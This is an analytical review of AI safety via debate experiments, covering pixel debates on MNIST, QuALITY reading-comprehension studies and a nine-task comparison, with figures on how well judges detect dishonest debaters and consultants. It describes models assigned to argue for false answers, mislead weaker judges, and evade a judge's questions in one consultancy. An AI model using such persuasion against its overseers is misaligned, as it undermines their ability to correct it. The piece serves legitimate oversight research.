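*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the first of these experiments, which involved no language. It used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Two players see the digit, but the judge, a small neural network, does not. One player claims the true digit and the other a false one. They take turns uncovering one pixel at a time until four or six are visible, and the player whose digit gets the higher score from the judge wins. Both players choose their moves with a search program that tries thousands of continuations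 against the judge.

Irving and colleagues had trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels. Given six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the two players chose the six pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy was 48.2% and the honest player's win rate was 85.2%. This is a demanding test, since to win on an image the honest player had to beat all nine false digits, each in a separate game. The size of the gain depended on making the liar commit to one digit at the start. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

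After naming their digits, the players cannot argue and can only reveal true pixels, so the gain over random pixels comes entirely from which pixels they choose. Irving and colleagues compare debate only with random pixels. An honest player choosing all six pixels alone would presumably do better than debate, but a liar choosing all six would do great damage, and having an opponent protects the judge against this.

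The rules also let players uncover only pixels that belong to the digit's strokes, so they cannot show that something is missing from the image. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, probably because the honest player could not uncover the dark spot where an 8 would have had a stroke. Showing that something is missing is also a problem when the evidence is text.

In an informal version for people, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and talk freely to a judge who cannot see it. Each debater may reveal only one pixel per game. If one claims that a spot is green and the other does not reveal a pixel there to disprove it, the judge can take the claim as true. Irving and colleagues found it extremely hard to lie in this game, though they ran no formal test. Because either debater could reveal a pixel to disprove a false claim, the judge can rely on many claims that nobody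 checks, and argument matters a great deal.

Their one condition for all such games is that the revealed evidence must be true. Nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails, for example, if nobody shows the coin. They also acknowledge that the debaters in this design know more than the judge instead of reasoning better, because in 2018 few systems could reason better than a human judge.

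### Two studies in which the judge could skim the story

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) tested the idea on QuALITY's long stories, with people in every role. Fourteen freelance writers each argued for one of two answers in up to 500 characters and attached one to three snippets from the story. Each time a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned $0.10 if it was right and $0.50 if it was wrong. The arguments covered about 1,470 questions, each judged by three of 194 crowd workers. The judges could open the whole story, but only for 90 seconds.

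Some judges had only the story, some also had snippets, and some had the arguments as well. About half of the questions had a wrong option that had tempted hurried readers and that careful readers considered the best decoy. On these questions, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with snippets added, and 71.7% with both snippets and arguments added. On the other questions, adding arguments to the snippets lowered accuracy by 2.8 or 4.6 points, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option. Nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a survey said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

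The writers had worked separately, so neither side answered the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether this was the problem by having ten writers add counter-arguments. Sixteen judges, the better half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain. With snippets from both turns but no arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. With arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant. It was also small when the researchers rewarded abstention more strongly (66.7% right without arguments, 64.7% with them). Annotators rated a sample of the arguments above seven out of ten on average, so bad writing is not an obvious explanation.

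### Human debaters and a hidden story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge. Their 19 participants, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of certified quotes, which were the only parts of the story the judge saw. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round. In 91% of the debates, the judge's initial probabilities for the two answers were between 45% and 55%, so hiding the text removed nearly all prior knowledge.

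Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Michael and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.04, and with samples of this size the 95% interval for the difference is about 0 to 21 percentage points. The comparison was also not fully randomised. They began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy baseline only in June, and the group of participants changed in between. They added partial controls for this.

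Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, with people still judging. Accuracy was 78% in 87 debates and 80% in 76 consultancies. GPT-4 was a poor debater. Its density of new quotes was less than half that of human debaters, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who chose the right answer 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong one, compared with 60% for a human consultant. Consultancy is a much stronger baseline when the consultant rarely deceives the judge. The questions came from the same source throughout, so changing who argued was enough to remove the difference between the protocols.

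### Model debaters and model judges

In autumn 2023, Radhakrishnan published a progress update on debate research at Anthropic, again on QuALITY. The debates had a single turn, with models as judges and debaters trained by reinforcement learning. Kenton and colleagues later called the results promising, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) cited the update as work that failed to raise accuracy significantly through training.

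*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) reported a clear positive result with model debaters. The strongest debater was GPT-4-Turbo, which drafted 16 arguments per turn, and another model call picked the most persuasive one. In the human trial, 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The table shows the share of correct verdicts.

| Judges | No help | Assigned consultancy | Debate | Whole story |
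|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |

The human scores in the table are not perfectly matched. People would remember a question they had already judged, so the 60% comes from a separate batch of 24 questions. The estimate for people who read the whole story comes from the annotators who originally checked QuALITY. Model judges do not have the memory problem, and when Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with them on 400 questions, debate again beat consultancy.

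Khan and colleagues also held a tournament among 20 debaters of varying skill. The more often a debater won against other debaters, the more accurate the judge was when that debater argued against a copy of itself. In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants lowered the judge's accuracy. The tournament result is arguably the more important finding for training, since a developer would reward systems for winning and would want accuracy to rise as a result.

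Arnesen and colleagues tested this by training a debater. They first trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to imitate human and GPT-4 debaters. It then debated copies of itself, and training favoured the speeches that left the judge most confident in the speaker's answer, without using an answer key. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had further trained on human verdicts from the two earlier studies. Training the debater to win raised the judge's accuracy by four points (*p* < 10⁻⁶), while training a consultant to persuade brought no such improvement.

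All of these models are obsolete, and the figures show what debaters and judges could do in 2023 and 2024. The percentages would probably be different today, but the designs are still worth studying because later experiments copied them.

### What a certified quote certifies

The studies with a hidden story depend on a tool that stops debaters from inventing evidence. In Khan and colleagues' version, the tool checks only passages that the debater has tagged as quotations, and it looks for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. Judges are told to trust only verified quotations, but model judges sometimes believed unverified ones.

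The tool also influences which arguments reach the judge. When a debater drafts 16 arguments, the tool checks their quotations before a model that cannot see the story picks the most persuasive draft. This gives drafts with verified quotations an advantage. Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters used more verified quotations, so part of what they measured as persuasiveness may be skill at finding the right passage.

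A genuine quotation may still not support the answer it is attached to. One of Parrish and colleagues' questions asks about an alien ship that has trapped a group of people. The right answer is that the ship wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is the same except that the recipients are bounty hunters. The two writers, each arguing for one answer, attached the same exchange, in which the machine begs a passenger not to hurt himself because its masters would be displeased. One writer presented this as proof of the right answer, while the other argued that masters who insist on undamaged captives must be bounty hunters.

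The writer for the right answer gave the best reply, which is that the story never mentions bounty hunters. But no quotation can show that something is absent from a story, just as no stroke pixel could show that a 5 was not an 8. A judge with access to the story could search it for the word, but one who sees only quotations has to decide whom to believe. The opponent's failure to produce a passage about bounty hunters is still a strong hint. In Khan and colleagues' trial, human judges got 26% of their wrong verdicts partly because the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

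### How much is evidence and how much is argument

Khan and colleagues' scores allow a first, rough estimate of how much of debate's benefit comes from giving the judge quotations. Assigned consultancy also provides quotations, but only from one side, which is wrong half the time. It raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 78%, which is 18 of the 28 points that separate debate from no help. For model judges, it accounted for only 6 of 28 points.

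The small gain for models may be due more to the judges than to consultancy. Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo, before they retrained it, agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. Since the consultant is right half the time, a judge that agrees this often cannot score above 78%, even if it accepts every correct answer.

Arnesen and colleagues also separated the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of hearing them respond to each other. In double consultancy, the judge reads two consultants arguing for opposite answers, neither of whom has seen the other's speeches. This closed most of the gap between ordinary consultancy and debate, so rebuttal accounted for only a small part of debate's advantage. However, debate improved as the debaters became more skilled, while double consultancy did not improve with more skilled consultants, so rebuttal may matter more with better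 debaters.

Khan and colleagues ran two further trials with GPT-4-Turbo debaters. In one, GPT-4-Turbo also judged, and the debaters could present only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone and much more accurate with quotations alone than with the usual mixture. Any argument in the debaters' own words helped the side defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues kept the mixture because people find it more natural to read, so their headline figure for model judges comes from a format they knew was worse for those judges.

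Debates in the other trial ran for up to six rounds, and accuracy was highest after one or two. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge did not fall in longer debates, while weaker judges became less accurate. GPT-4-Turbo rated the wrong side's arguments as less convincing in later rounds, but it did not reach more correct verdicts. Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions, and model judges were slightly less accurate when they could.

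The human judges' mistakes also suggest that verdicts depended on the evidence debaters presented. The most common cause of wrong answers in debates, present in 67% of cases, was that the honest debater had picked poor quotations. In a survey of 16 of these judges, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. Michael and colleagues similarly found that, with human debaters, 46% of the mistaken verdicts involved an honest debater who failed to present important evidence.

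More evidence does not always lead to better verdicts, though. In Michael and colleagues' study, human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and human debaters only 3.5%, yet judges did better in the debates. A dishonest consultant can quote at length and leave out the one passage that matters, which was a factor in 52% of the consultancies where the judge was wrong. In a debate, the opponent can quote that passage. Michael and colleagues suggest that having an opponent also makes unsupported claims more credible, because the judge can assume the opponent would have replied to a false one.

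In the quotations-only trial, two opposed debaters still chose passages to win. The trial resembles the digit game, in which the players also communicate only by selecting true evidence. Most of debate's benefit on hidden-text tasks therefore seems to come from letting each side select evidence, with the written argument adding little or, for the model judges of the time, doing harm. It is uncertain whether the same holds for people, because none of these trials gave human judges quotations without either the story or an argument to explain them. The main comparisons also lack a judge who receives passages chosen by a neutral search, so they cannot separate the effect of having relevant passages from the effect of having opponents choose them.

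### Why some studies found a gain and others did not

The negative results for debate in 2022 and the later positive ones come from different comparisons, listed in the next table, so the common explanation that the debaters improved may not account for the change. Differences are in percentage points of correct verdicts.

| Study | What the judge saw of the story | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
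| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | All of it, for 90 seconds | Snippets with arguments against snippets alone | −1.6 to −4.6 |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | All of it, for up to five minutes | Snippets with arguments against snippets alone | −2.0 to −2.6 |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotations | Debate against consultancy | +10 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Quotations | Debate against consultancy | −2 |
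| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Quotations | Debate against consultancy | +10 |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Quotations | Debate against no help | +28 |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | Quotations | Debate against consultancy | +22 |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | Quotations | Quotations with arguments against quotations alone | Clearly negative (shown only in a chart) |

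Parrish and colleagues gave their baseline judges the snippets, so they measured only what the arguments added. Later researchers compared debate with a judge who had either no evidence or evidence from a single, possibly dishonest source. In the later work, the quotations-only trial is the closest match to Parrish and colleagues' 2022 comparison, and there too the judges did worse with arguments, so the null and positive studies agree on that point.

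Other differences make it impossible to attribute the 2023 gain to the hidden story alone. Parrish and colleagues' writers never met their judges, while Michael and colleagues' debaters, most of whom had experience of competitive debate, answered each other and the judge live. The judges in that study also learned the right answer after every session and could improve with practice. In the 2022 studies, judges with the story and snippets were already right about three quarters of the time, so persuasive arguments for wrong answers could turn many more correct judgements into incorrect ones.

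The two sets of results with GPT-4 models and human judges are harder to reconcile. Michael and colleagues measured 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy, while Khan and colleagues measured 88% and 78% in their trial. The main difference is therefore in debate. Selecting the best of 16 drafts probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Khan and colleagues had already run a series of smaller trials, the first with a GPT-4 model that wrote a single draft, and human judges scored between 86% and 92% on the fixed debates in all of them. The two groups also used different instructions, length limits and stopping rules, and Michael and colleagues say they may not have optimised GPT-4's instructions enough.

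### The case for hidden text and the case against it

Khan and colleagues recommend QuALITY for debate research for practical reasons. Withholding the story from the judge creates a knowledge gap with a known source, even when one model plays every role. Experimenters can use the strongest available model as the judge, and it cannot ignore the debate and answer from its own knowledge. Few people have read the stories because they are decades-old science fiction. Models may have been trained on them, since the texts are in the public domain, but model judges scored 48% without help, which suggests they did not recall the answers.

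Khan and colleagues also used the dataset's annotations to filter the hard subset, keeping only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated answerable and unambiguous. The remaining questions are hard to answer quickly but have a clear answer in the text.

The wrong answers are also unusually easy to defend, because a long story nearly always contains some lines that seem to support them. On sets such as MMLU, by contrast, Khan and colleagues found that a model arguing for a wrong answer often conceded or pointed out the flaw in its own argument, and changing its instructions did not stop this. A judge facing such a debater looks very accurate, although the protocol has not been tested against deception.

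The same selection makes the task more favorable to debate than most real disputes are. The experimenters removed questions that careful readers dispute, and the evidence for the remaining ones is in a text of about 7,000 tokens that a program can search easily and without error. Michael and colleagues add that their judges had no strong opinions at the start, so the results do not show whether a debate can correct a mistaken belief.

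Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings in which debaters can provide verified evidence. Without the quotation tool, they point out, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story and the judge could not tell. They expect other fields to need other tools, such as simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics. A strong model may also know things from its training that it cannot trace to any source. A person supervising such a model would have no text to check, so searching for matching words would not help.

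The closest real-world counterpart to the QuALITY task is a supervisor who could answer the question by reading everything but doesn't have the time, as with a literature review. A debate that reveals 3.5% of the text is useful to that supervisor. It is less useful to one who can read the material, since model judges scored 92.5% with the whole story and 76% through debate. The task also doesn't test the capability gap, which Kenton and colleagues consider more important. Khan and colleagues also tried debate with no text hidden from the judge, and it generally did not help with the models of the time.

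## Nine question sets under one procedure

To find out how much debate's good results on QuALITY depend on the hidden text, researchers need to run the same protocols on questions where the judge can see everything. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in 2024, using nearly the same procedure across nine tasks. Their models are as dated as those in the QuALITY studies, but the comparisons between tasks are still useful.

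### The design

With 128 questions per task, the study took about five million model calls. The three extractive tasks are QuALITY, BoolQ, and a version of GPQA in which the debaters, but not the judge, can read an expert's explanation of the answer. The five closed tasks are MMLU, GSM8K, PrOntoQA, TruthfulQA, and ordinary GPQA. The only multimodal task is MMMU, whose questions include images that the judge also sees.

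Kenton and colleagues give an example of each type. The extractive question asks whether the cystic duct is the same as the bile duct, and the judge cannot see the passage that answers it. The closed question asks how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the two answer options are short programs. The multimodal question shows two things and asks whether one or both harm potatoes.

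In the main experiments, Gemini Pro 1.5 plays every debater and consultant. The judge is Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 or Gemini Pro 1.5. Gemma is the weakest judge, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are about equally good, and Gemini Pro 1.5 is the best. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could read images, so on MMMU the judge and the debaters are always the same model.

The six protocols are direct answering without the text, direct answering with the text (on extractive tasks only), assigned consultancy, debate, open consultancy, and open debate.

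The procedure differs slightly across task types because only extractive tasks include the quotation tool and its instructions. A difference between extractive and closed results may therefore come partly from the certified evidence and not only from the information gap.

Kenton and colleagues test whether two protocols differ by comparing their results on the same questions. They randomly swap the two protocols' results within questions, repeat this 10,000 times, and count how often the shuffled difference is as large as the real one. They plot the nine sets separately but run these tests only by judge and task type, so the *p*-values below apply to pooled sets.

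### Debate against direct answering

The table compares debate with a judge who answers alone and without the text.

| Judge | Extractive (3 sets) | Closed (5 sets) | Multimodal (MMMU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Direct answering better | Not possible |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (*p* = 0.037) | Not possible |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) | Not possible |
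| Gemini Pro 1.5, same model as the debaters | Debate better | Direct answering better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.11) |

On extractive tasks, the earlier QuALITY result held up with different models and additional question sets. Every judge, including Gemma, was even more accurate when it read the text itself than when two stronger models argued over it.

On closed tasks, the benefit mostly disappears. Kenton and colleagues base their interpretation on two of the four judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, and conclude that debate has a small benefit or none. They set aside Gemini Pro 1.5 because it is no weaker than the debaters, so its results are little evidence about overseeing a stronger system, and Gemma because it is probably too weak to benefit much from a debate.

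The purpose of the study justifies setting aside Gemini Pro 1.5, but the case for setting aside Gemma is weaker. Scalable oversight is meant for supervisors far less capable than the system they oversee, so if debate stops helping when the gap becomes too wide, that is an important finding. These two judges are also the only ones for which debate did harm on closed tasks.

The one positive result is also fragile. If debate made no difference to any of the four judges and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 14% chance of at least one *p*-value of 0.037 or lower. The results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 don't clearly disagree either. A *p*-value of 0.037 corresponds to a difference about 2.1 standard errors from zero, and a *p*-value of 0.1 to about 1.6. If both differences favour debate and are about equally precise, they are compatible with the same small gain. A gain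 of two or three points would be hard to confirm with this design. If the verdicts with and without debate differ on a fifth of the 640 closed questions, the 95% interval for the gain is about plus or minus 3.5 points.

In a side experiment to their work on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues had already tried debate on a few question sets with no hidden text and found no advantage over direct answering. But their judge was always the same model as the debaters, so their result corresponds to the bottom row of the table, where Gemini Pro 1.5 judges copies of itself, and doesn't show whether debate helps a weaker judge.

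### What MMMU adds

The MMMU results cannot settle whether debate works when questions include pictures. MMMU is the only multimodal set, with 128 questions, and the only available judge was as strong as the debaters. If verdicts under two protocols differed on a fifth of the questions, the gap in accuracy would have to reach nearly eight points to be statistically significant.

The set does help test whether closed tasks show no benefit simply because the judge has too little room to improve. In the open-role experiments, Gemini Pro 1.5's direct answers were right on 84% of closed questions and 71% of MMMU questions. The judge therefore had 29 points of headroom on MMMU, nearly twice the 16 points on closed tasks, yet debate still made no significant difference. Headroom alone does not seem to be enough for debate to help. When the debaters have no information the judge lacks, debate may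 add little, however often the judge is wrong.

It is safer to treat debate's lead over consultancy on MMMU as uncertain. In their main text, Kenton and colleagues describe consultancy as significantly worse than the other protocols, but in an appendix they write that debate and consultancy differ with a low *p*-value, "though not for the multimodal case".

### Sets of the same type can differ

Averaging the sets by type hides differences in what the judge has to do. Among the extractive sets, answering QuALITY questions requires the text, while answering BoolQ questions may not. Kenton and colleagues still report that, in their experience, BoolQ showed many of the same overall patterns, and they recommend it for a first check of a new protocol because its passages are short.

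The BoolQ example also shows that the quotation tool checks quotations literally. The debater assigned to argue that the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct quotes a sentence saying that the common bile duct "is formed by the union of" the cystic duct and another duct. That sentence refutes the claim, since two ducts that join to form a third are not the same as it. The tool marks the quotation as unverified, but only because the debater replaced some words with an ellipsis, so the text no longer matches the source.

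A change to the judge's instructions also affected the sets unequally. When Kenton and colleagues showed Gemma six worked examples before each debate, it failed to give usable answers on QuALITY, GPQA with explanations and GSM8K. They suspect the longer input caused this. Two of these sets are extractive and one is closed, so grouping the sets by length of material gives a different split from grouping them by whether they have a hidden text.

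The clearest contrast within the closed type comes from 24 debates in which Gemini Pro 1.5, the strongest judge, picked the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues read the transcripts, twelve from PrOntoQA and twelve from TruthfulQA, to find the cause of each mistake.

| Main cause of the wrong verdict | PrOntoQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| The judge made a logical error | 11 | 1 |
| The honest debater argued badly | 1 | 2 |
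| The question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater exploited this | 0 | 6 |
| The judge overlooked part of the question | 0 | 2 |
| The judge would have needed outside information | 0 | 1 |

On PrOntoQA, when the judge reached the wrong verdict, the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the opponent's proof, but the judge failed to use the point. A better judge, or a program that checks each step, could correct many of these verdicts. Neither would help with the six ambiguous questions on TruthfulQA, because the debaters were in effect arguing over what the question meant. A more skilled dishonest debater might exploit such questions more often.

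These are selected failures, so they do not show how often debate fails on either set. The judge was also the same model as the debaters. Still, the two sets count equally towards the average for closed tasks, and the same average would need different remedies depending on which set the mistakes came from.

TruthfulQA also shows how a judge can reject a claim it cannot check. In one consultancy, the consultant must argue that an AI system first beat a professional Go player in 1996. The judge asks for the name of the program, the name of the player and a source. The consultant names a program but no opponent, then says that old records are hard to find. The judge chooses 2016 instead, citing the consultant's evasions. But the judge may already have known the answer, and the consultant had mentioned AlphaGo's 2016 victory in its opening argument.

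### GPQA with and without the explanation

The two versions of GPQA allow a comparison that no other pair of sets in the study does, because their questions come from the same source and a judge answering alone sees a question and two options in both. The judge's unaided accuracy should therefore be the same, apart from sampling error. If debate helps more when the debaters have the explanation, the cause cannot be that the judge started from a lower score. Most other extractive and closed sets differ in subject, difficulty and the judge's prior knowledge all at once.

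Kenton and colleagues designed the pair for this comparison and plot both versions. But they do not discuss the comparison in their text, and their significance tests pool each version with other question sets, so the pair is more useful for its design than for its reported results.

Even as a design, the version with the explanation makes the debaters more competent as well as giving them information that the judge lacks. Without the explanation, they have to work out very hard science questions themselves and may both not know the answer, whereas with it they both know which answer is right and why. If debate worked better in this version, that might only show that informed debaters are more useful than uninformed ones.

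The explanation also favours the honest debater, because an expert wrote it to show that one answer is right. The dishonest debater has to find quotations in a document written to support a different answer. Any advantage for debate on this task is probably larger than it would be with a neutral source.

Finally, the quotation tool and the instructions change along with the access. In the extractive version, the judge's instructions describe a physics question as a reading-comprehension question about a short article that the judge has not read. An extra condition that gave the debaters the explanation but no way to certify quotations would separate some of these factors. A gain in that condition would come from the debaters' knowledge, and any further gain with the tool would come from the certification. Kenton and colleagues also restricted MMMU to 2,035 questions that come with explanations,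 so that they could later build a similar pair with images.

### Assigned consultancy as a baseline

Debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task, with the doubt about MMMU already mentioned. This is the study's most consistent result, but it is harder to interpret than it looks. Debate's lead over consultancy has two parts:

(debate − consultancy) = (debate − direct answering) + (direct answering − consultancy).

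Debate's lead over consultancy combines the help that debate gives the judge with the harm that consultancy does. On closed tasks, the help from debate is small, absent or negative for every judge, so most of the lead must come from the harm done by consultancy. The judges would have done better answering without the consultant. On extractive tasks, debate helps every judge except Gemma.

This clarifies the objection that assigned consultancy is a weak baseline. Debate can look good merely by doing less damage than consultancy does. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore limits the finding to assigned consultancy.

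One reply is that assigned consultancy is a deliberate worst case that an oversight method has to withstand, so doing less damage has some value. The other, which the same paper supports, is that consultancy resembles ordinary use, in which a person questions a single AI system. Open consultancy is the closer match, though, because in ordinary use the system chooses its own answer.

The study also lacks a baseline like the answer-only condition of Elasky and colleagues, which tells the judge which answer the stronger model prefers. For the closed tasks, the published figures show roughly how this baseline would have performed if the judge had always accepted that answer. Gemini Pro 1.5 answered 84% of these questions correctly by itself. It did worse when judging debates, and the other judges did worse still. Adopting the strong model's own answer would therefore have beaten debate with all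 four judges, although, like OpenTrust, it would have involved no oversight.

### When the AI system chooses the answer

For the open protocols, Kenton and colleagues reused the assigned conversations and treated Gemini Pro 1.5's direct answer as its choice. The model chose correctly on 88% of the extractive questions, where it could read the text, compared with 84% of the closed questions and 71% of the MMMU questions.

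Judges agreed with a consultant at least as often as with the equivalent debater, the protagonist. In open consultancy, they were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen correctly or not, so Youden's J was close to zero. In open debate, judges accepted somewhat fewer correct choices but rejected many more wrong ones.

Which protocol has the higher accuracy again depends on *c*, the share of questions on which the AI system is right. If debate costs *x* points of accuracy on questions where the system chose correctly and gains *y* points where it chose wrongly, debate comes out ahead only if

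*y*/*x* > *c*/(1 − *c*).

At the observed rates, the gain has to be more than 7.3 times the loss on extractive tasks, 5.3 times on closed tasks and 2.4 times on MMMU. Open consultancy was more accurate on extractive tasks. On closed tasks and MMMU, the two protocols were about equal with the strongest judge, but consultancy did better with weaker judges on closed tasks.

On extractive tasks, debate therefore beats consultancy when the experimenters assign the answers, but loses to it when the system chooses. Both versions use the same questions, models and conversations, but the open version removes most of the cases in which the consultant argues for something false.

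Kenton and colleagues regard rejecting the strong model's mistakes as perhaps the most important ability for training, and open debate does this best on every type of task. The evidence for this is weaker than the study's size suggests, because the strong model made few mistakes. With 128 questions per set, it chose wrongly on about 46 extractive questions, 102 closed questions and 37 MMMU questions. For an accuracy near 50% on these questions, the 95% intervals would be roughly plus or minus 14, 10 and 16 percentage points.

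Question difficulty also affects the comparison. When consultants argued for wrong answers, judges did worse if the consultant had chosen the answer than if the experimenters had assigned it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average, so the judge is less able to notice the mistake. Assigned wrong answers fall on easy and hard questions alike. If so, an experiment that relies on them will tend to overestimate how well a judge catches the mistakes a strong model makes on its own.

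Another drawback of reusing the transcripts is that the consultant was instructed to win and was not told that its assigned answer would later count as its choice. A model free to choose might express doubt or argue less hard, and a judge could use such signals. The debate version also required the second debater to disagree, even when it would have chosen the same answer as the protagonist. Kenton and colleagues suggest letting both debaters choose freely, which might lead the judge to reject fewer correct answers.

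### Stronger debaters and better verdicts

Khan and colleagues had found that verdicts on QuALITY tended to be more accurate when the debaters were more skilled. Kenton and colleagues tested whether this trend holds on other tasks by having five debaters compete: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and a version of Gemini Pro 1.5 that drafts four arguments and picks the most persuasive. Each debate had only opening statements, and Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 pairings spread evenly over the nine tasks.

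They summarised the results as Elo ratings, a system familiar from chess. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the expected share of wins for the first is

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/500)).

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 61% of the time.

On extractive tasks, stronger models had higher ratings, and the judge was more accurate when they debated. On closed tasks, both the ratings and the judge's accuracy varied less. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge depends more on the debaters when they have information it cannot see.

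This can compress the ratings strongly. Suppose one debater wins 75% of the time when the judge relies entirely on the arguments, which is a lead of about 239 points. If the judge instead decides 80% of questions from its own knowledge, the stronger debater wins only half of those debates, because each debater has the right side equally often. Its overall share of wins falls to 55% and its lead shrinks to about 44 points, although it argues as well as before. Debaters with similar ratings on closed tasks may therefore differ in skill.

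The choice of judge makes the closed-task result even harder to interpret. Gemini Pro 1.5 was at least as capable as every debater, so it never oversaw a stronger system. The weaker Gemini Pro 1.0 gave somewhat similar results as a judge, though it rated Gemma's arguments relatively higher. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that models prefer the style of their own family. If so, the ratings partly measure similarity to the judge rather than skill.

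Every debater did better with the correct answer than with the wrong one, and arguing for the truth was often easier, especially on closed tasks. But this advantage grew only slightly with debater skill on extractive tasks and showed no clear trend on closed ones. Choosing the best of four drafts seemed to raise a debater's rating without significantly improving verdicts. These results give little reason to expect that training debaters to win would make judges more accurate on closed tasks. However, nobody trained the debaters in this study, and training might teach them to use rebuttals in ways that instructions do not.

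### Other explanations for the results on closed tasks

Kenton and colleagues suspect that direct answering had an unfair advantage over judging because developers tune language models to answer questions, not to judge debates. This is plausible, but the study's own checks give it little support. Showing the judges six examples produced no significant improvement. Asking them to reason before answering either made no difference or made them worse, perhaps because a weak judge then relied on its own poor reasoning instead of the debaters' better arguments.

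Neither check replaces training the judge. In a small, informal experiment described online, GPT-3.5 learned to judge debates between copies of GPT-4o about MMLU questions. It then did better on new questions than a version trained to answer without debates. The advantage disappeared when GPT-4o was the judge. This fits the idea that a weaker judge can learn to benefit from debate, but it is one unreviewed result on one closed set.

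Training for honesty may also have made the debaters poor at defending falsehoods, a weakness that Khan and colleagues had seen on MMLU. This cannot explain why debate failed to help on closed tasks, because a debater who lies badly should make the judge's work easier. If anything, it makes the result more worrying, because debate gave little or no benefit even against opponents who may have been bad at lying. Repeating the study with models trained only to be helpful would show how much this matters.

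The order of the answers may also have affected the results. Judges tended to prefer an answer because of its position, more so in debate than under other protocols. Kenton and colleagues randomised the order, so this bias should not favour the right or the wrong answer overall, but it can still cause mistakes. If position alone decides 10% of verdicts, half of those will be wrong. A judge who is otherwise right 90% of the time then loses four percentage points of accuracy, while one who is otherwise right 60% of the time loses only one. Position bias would therefore lower debate's accuracy most on the tasks where judges are already good, which is where debate did badly.

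### Results that hold across tasks

The advantage of debate over assigned consultancy has the broadest support. Kenton and colleagues report that debate was ahead on all tasks, although the individual differences need not be significant. If the two protocols were equally good, one of them would come first on all nine sets by chance in about one in 256 studies. GPQA appears twice, and the more cautious choice of counting it once raises that to one in 128.

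On every type of task, one round of debate was about as good as three, and it made little difference whether the debaters spoke simultaneously or in turn. The lack of benefit from extra rounds on closed tasks is a mildly bad sign for debate, because the judge has no certified quotations on those tasks and the debaters' criticisms of each other should matter most.

By contrast, debate's clear advantage over direct answering appears only on the extractive tasks, as does the link between debater skill and accuracy. The small gain on closed tasks comes from one judge, GPT-3.5. The later *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes its results as consistent with these mixed findings when nothing is hidden from the judge. It also records what each judge believed before the debate, whereas Kenton and colleagues report only overall accuracies, so their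 repair and spoil rates are unknown.

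## Experiments on code, logic and mathematics that can be checked by machine

In the nine-set study of 2024, debate gave judges little or no help once they could see everything the debaters saw. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues also let the judge see everything, but found much larger gains on some tasks. They used stronger models and a different debate format, but they also chose their tasks differently.

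### Which tasks survived the selection

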